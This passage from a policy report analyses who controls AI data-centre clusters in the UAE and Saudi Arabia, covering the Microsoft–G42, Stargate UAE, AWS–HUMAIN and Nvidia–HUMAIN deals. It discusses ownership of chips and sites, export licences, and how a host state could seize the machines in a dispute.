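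Chavez expected licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. The July rule removed the licences that would have imposed these terms on approved buyers in the UAE. The terms may apply to HUMAIN, but its licence is not public.

### Microsoft and G42

The Microsoft partnership is the oldest of the four and the best documented. In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to move important parts of its computing to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That September, the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE, with limits on access and use. G42 owns the data centre and runs the building, and Microsoft runs Azure inside it.

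Microsoft has since put far more into infrastructure than into shares. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) reports that it plans to spend over $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE from 2026 to 2029. That would bring its total there since 2023 to $15.2 billion, about ten times the price of the stake. Spending on this scale suggests that Microsoft buys the chips it operates, though Chavez does not name their owner. The chips are in G42's building, so the UAE could keep them in a dispute even if Microsoft clearly owned them.

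Microsoft and G42 set the terms of their partnership in an unpublished contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the contract is between the two companies, which negotiated it with input from the American and Emirati governments. They agreed to comply with American export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. Microsoft has said that G42 would check its customers to exclude Chinese companies. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. A breach can lead to financial penalties, and either company's claim would go to arbitrators in London instead of an Emirati court.

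Suppose G42 let a Chinese company use the Microsoft-run machines through a front company. Microsoft could close the account from the control plane that day without invoking the contract. The agreement would also let it raise the breach with the committee and seek a penalty through arbitration in London. Arbitration commonly takes many months, so any penalty would come long after Microsoft had closed the account. An award would still be useful because courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, including courts in the United States, where Core42 has a site. The US government could not bring the case itself because it is not a party to the agreement. It would depend on Microsoft, which partly owns G42 and might prefer to settle quietly.

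Chavez concludes that the agreement appears to cover only the Azure environments that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. It would not cover the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 itself, which depend on G42's own compliance environment. If G42 received 100,000 chips a year outside the agreement, Microsoft would supervise a smaller share of G42's computing, even if no one broke a commitment.

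The July rule made the agreement more important by ending the licence conditions while leaving the contract in force. Any ban on Chinese customers written into the agreement still applies, but if the agreement only requires G42 to follow American export law, its restrictions loosened when the law did. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case without seeing the text.

G42 made some of its best-known concessions outside the agreement. It removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and promised to check business partners against a consolidated US government list of restricted parties. Chavez treats these as G42's own policies, so G42 could presumably reverse them without owing Microsoft a penalty. He also reports that Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault", a separate secure area inside the G42 site for advanced chips and model weights. This would make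 it harder for G42's technicians to reach the chips, but Microsoft has not said publicly whether it built one.

### Stargate UAE

Zanon points out that people often confuse Stargate UAE with the larger campus around it. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The later phases were still only plans in October 2026.

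It was unclear whether even the first phase was running by then. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country but did not specify which site they were for, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. A Khazna executive quoted in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) expected to hand the capacity over to customers before the end of the year. In late October Zanon still described the 200 megawatts as expected and the progress as unclear.

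The executive's phrase suggests that Khazna will act as a landlord, supplying a powered and cooled building in which its customers run the machines. That fits the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement that G42 would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". The department also reserved the computing for big American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. Chavez likewise expected American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle to run the AI systems while the UAE owned and ran the facilities, but noted that the details were still pending.

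Nobody has announced whether Oracle or OpenAI will hold the credentials for the control plane. Oracle is a cloud company and OpenAI usually rents its computing, so if they keep to those roles in Abu Dhabi, Oracle could suspend OpenAI's access. If OpenAI runs its own machines in Khazna's buildings, no other company could close its account, and the site owner could stop it only by cutting the power or locking the doors.

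It is also unclear who will own the chips. G42 reportedly funds and owns the project. Chavez put its cost at about $14.4 billion, but The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, gives $30 billion. At Epoch AI's rates, $14.4 billion would cover little more than the land, buildings and utility works, while $30 billion would also cover most of the machines. If G42 is paying the larger sum, it probably owns many of the chips that American companies will run.

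Chavez gives the project's usual chip count, about 100,000 GB300 chips for the first phase, but that figure probably covers only the first 200 megawatts. A full gigawatt would hold about 500,000, as many as the UAE could reportedly import in a year.

Ownership of the chips affects who needs permission to receive them. The July rule covers all subsidiaries of the American companies but only the G42 companies it names, and Khazna is not among them. G42 can avoid this problem by having one of the named companies take delivery, but then different G42 companies would hold the chips and the building.

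The Emirati state largely controls the electricity supply. State-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together, and two of them are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically to supply data centres. The UAE does not yet let companies buy electricity directly from a generator under a private contract, according to an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Zanon cites. American operators would therefore depend on state utilities for any power not generated on site.

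Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country, after the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites. In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would give each site its own grid connection and guards. A site built for Emirati military data would probably be harder for American companies to enter or inspect than a commercial campus.

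Stargate UAE has no publicly known equivalent of Microsoft's assurance agreement. It falls under a broader partnership between the US and UAE governments, in which the UAE promised to prevent chip diversion and to work with Washington on customer checks. Reuters reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for the chips. These are promises between governments, so a London arbitrator could not award OpenAI or Oracle damages if the UAE broke them.

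### AWS and HUMAIN

AWS has two projects in Saudi Arabia. One is an ordinary cloud region, a $5.3 billion Amazon investment that was due to open in December 2026. The other is the AI Zone, a cluster for AI work in Riyadh that AWS and HUMAIN announced in May 2025 as part of a joint investment of more than $5 billion, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone*. The similar sums are easy to confuse. The headline of Rijo (2026), *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*, attributes the region's funding to the AI Zone, although the article itself separates them.

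The AI Zone has become smaller, or at least slower. In November 2025 the companies planned up to 150,000 accelerators (AI chips), including Nvidia's GB300 and Amazon's own Trainium (Amazon, *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership*, 2025). By September 2026 they were promising up to 50 megawatts by 2028. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 150,000 chips would need 300 megawatts, and 50 megawatts would supply about 25,000. Trainium chips may draw less power than Nvidia's, but dividing 50 megawatts among 150,000 chips would leave only about 330 watts for each, including its share of the other equipment. Amazon may intend the 50 megawatts as a first stage, but it has not published dates for the rest.

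Chavez expected AWS to run the cloud layer on its own servers while HUMAIN built and ran Saudi AI models. The November 2025 announcement is vaguer, with both companies together to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips. The planned services, such as Bedrock, which gives customers access to finished AI models, belong to AWS and normally run under its control plane. AWS would therefore probably decide which jobs run and which accounts stay open, whatever HUMAIN's engineers do on site.

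HUMAIN will also resell AWS's services. A reseller often knows its customers better than the cloud company does and may manage their accounts. If HUMAIN takes that role in Riyadh, it could learn who uses part of the cluster and stop serving customers it had signed up, but it could not reassign AWS's machines. AWS would have to rely on HUMAIN for some of the customer checks that data centres are now expected to make under American rules.

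Neither AWS nor HUMAIN has disclosed who owns the Riyadh site. Chavez thought the joint investment suggested that they might share responsibility for the building. The lack of disclosure matters more here than in Abu Dhabi, where G42's ownership is at least reported. If HUMAIN owned the building, the crown prince's own company could cut the power and keep staff out itself, whereas if AWS owned it, the state would have to act through the police, a court or the grid.

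Amazon's exemption in the UAE does not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Amazon needs a licence for the advanced chips in Riyadh. No published contract like Microsoft's covers the AI Zone. Oversight seems to depend on export law, Saudi regulation and the two companies' compliance staff.

### Nvidia and HUMAIN

In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia is a supplier. HUMAIN buys the chips, owns them and runs them, so one Saudi company holds most of the powers that the other projects divide between two or three parties. Chavez considered this the strongest case of host autonomy among the four, and the one where Washington faced the highest risk that the host's aims would diverge from its own.

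In May 2025 the companies announced plans for several hundred thousand chips over five years and up to 500 megawatts of power, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. These first chips would need about 36 megawatts, or 7% of the planned maximum. Chavez found no disclosed export licence for them, but the November 2025 approval for up to 35,000 chips would have covered them.

In September 2026 HUMAIN launched a cloud on Nvidia's B300 systems that was already serving government bodies and businesses, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), which does not give the cloud's size. A separate cluster with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, was also running. The software company Adobe was to move some of its work onto HUMAIN's Qualcomm chips. Using three vendors protects HUMAIN against one supplier's prices or delays, but not against American export controls.

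The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October HUMAIN and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of further computing, about 27,000 chips. About 6,000 Blackwell chips were to arrive from late 2026. The other 21,000, from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The plan may also need approval beyond that of November 2025, because these 27,000 chips alone would exceed a ceiling of 35,000 GB300 equivalents if each Rubin chip counted as more than about 1.4 GB300 chips.

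HUMAIN has set aside 50 of the 70 Rubin megawatts for an American client that it has not named. That would be about 15,000 chips, more than half of the October plan. In the hypothetical cluster, an American cloud company stands between the American lab and the local firm, but here HUMAIN, a state-owned Saudi company, would hold the control plane. It could suspend the client, see how heavily the client used the chips and, unless the client used confidential computing, possibly read its model weights from memory. The client would have some leverage, because HUMAIN wants to sign up customers first and then use their contracts to attract outside finance.

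HUMAIN does not own every site it is involved in. It is developing a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, with the infrastructure company DataVolt, which will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The cloud provider Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the campus's first 100 megawatts from late 2027. The October announcements did not include locations for the new Nvidia chips, so sole ownership may describe HUMAIN's existing clusters better than its future ones.

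### The six powers in each deal

The table shows who would hold each power in normal operation. "Probably" marks an inference from a company's usual role or from its spending.

| Power | Microsoft–G42 | Stargate UAE | AWS–HUMAIN | Nvidia–HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Azure customers, including G42 | American cloud companies and approved providers | AWS customers, some of them through HUMAIN | HUMAIN's customers; an American client from 2027 |
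| Observe | Microsoft in detail; G42 through the committee and the site's power use | Probably Oracle or OpenAI; G42 through the site's power use | Probably AWS; HUMAIN for customers it signs up | HUMAIN |
| Exclude others | Microsoft by closing accounts; G42 by cutting power | Probably an American operator by closing accounts; G42 by cutting power | Probably AWS by closing accounts; the undisclosed site owner by cutting power | HUMAIN by either means |
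| Direct capacity | Microsoft | Probably an American operator | Probably AWS | HUMAIN |
| Remove the chips | Probably Microsoft as owner, but only with G42's cooperation | G42, if it owns them | Probably AWS as owner; depends on who holds the site | HUMAIN |
| Sustain operation | Microsoft and G42 | The American operator, G42 and the state utilities | AWS and the site owner, with American licences | HUMAIN, with Nvidia's software and American licences |
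| Documented or running | Microsoft's investment and its role as operator | Two buildings enclosed by August 2026 | The partners' announced plans | HUMAIN's cloud in service |
| Only announced | Microsoft's further spending to 2029 | 1 gigawatt, then a 5-gigawatt campus | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 | 21,000 Rubin chips from 2027 |
| Undisclosed | The agreement's text | Who holds the passwords; who owns the chips | Who owns the site | Licence terms; the American client's name |

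### American operation or host ownership

American officials have presented Stargate UAE as a way to keep Gulf AI infrastructure under American rather than Chinese influence. The case for this view rests mainly on who operates the clusters day to day. Microsoft can close an account in Abu Dhabi from its control plane, and AWS should be able to do the same in Riyadh. Under the reported split, American companies would also receive four of every five chips sent to the UAE, so even with full control of its own share, G42 would not control most of the country's computing.

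Some people who know the region expect its governments to accept this dependence. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf was deliberately making itself part of America's global computing network. The Emirati ambassador told an audience in May 2026 that his country had chosen American technology and was "not hedging."

Chavez is less confident that operation will be enough. He warns that unless legal arrangements are clear, the host's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence, whatever the parties intended. He argues that licence conditions give Washington little continuing control over a running system and little information about it, and that the problem grows as American companies become less involved in day-to-day operation. He does not conclude that the United States should stay out, because he thinks it would lose more influence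 by leaving these markets to Chinese companies. That is a reason to make the deals, but it does not address who would prevail at a site in a dispute.

The likely result depends on the dispute. If Washington wants one Emirati company removed from American-run machines, it can have the American operator do so, as in the hypothetical cluster. If the company uses G42's own chips, Washington has to persuade G42 to remove it.

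A break between the two governments would have a different result. If Washington ordered American companies to leave after the UAE had received one full year's allocation of 500,000 chips, G42 would keep running its 100,000. The other 400,000 would stop running but remain in Emirati buildings. If American companies owned those chips, the companies would leave behind servers and network equipment worth about $21 billion, based on the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses.

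G42 would be better placed to restart those machines than the local firm in the hypothetical cluster, because Core42 already runs clusters. Under the earlier assumptions for a seized cluster, the 500,000 chips would, after three years without deliveries, do about as much work as 160,000 new ones. That would be too little to compete with the leading AI developers but a great deal for Emirati ministries and companies. They could run open models, whose weights anyone can download, instead of American ones. Soliman names such models as one reason no single outside power will be able to act as gatekeeper for the Gulf's AI.

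The UAE would also lose a lot from a seizure. It wants to sell computing to foreign customers, who would have reason to avoid a country that had just seized other companies' machines. Its large investments in the United States would be exposed to American sanctions. It would put its defence partnership with Washington at risk while Iran was threatening its data centres. These losses make a seizure unlikely, so American companies may keep operating for many years without a challenge. But if the UAE decided to accept the losses, they would not help the companies keep control of the machines.

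The two readings differ less in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN already holds the passwords, the chips and at least some of the sites, so Washington cannot rely on American operation to protect its position at the Nvidia-supplied clusters. The United States can refuse to allow more chips, and Nvidia can stop supplying software and parts, but HUMAIN's existing machines would keep running for some time. The AI Zone would resemble the Microsoft arrangement, except that AWS might have to move its staff and accounts out of a building whose owner is not publicly known.

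The Commerce Department's programme for validated data centres, created in 2024, could have given Washington more information about such sites, because it approves operators in advance in return for audits and regular reports. No Gulf company appeared to have joined by October 2025. The July 2026 rule approves G42 and the American companies by name but does not set out similar audits.

For host countries whose legal systems cannot support reliable oversight, Chavez recommends direct contractual control, monitoring of running systems, and limited exposure to the most advanced models. Monitoring would help Washington notice a forbidden tenant or a growing site. Contractual control would help an American operator as long as the host honoured the contract. Limiting which models a lab keeps at the site would matter most after a seizure, but even without one, labs could not use their newest models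 on some of their largest clusters abroad.
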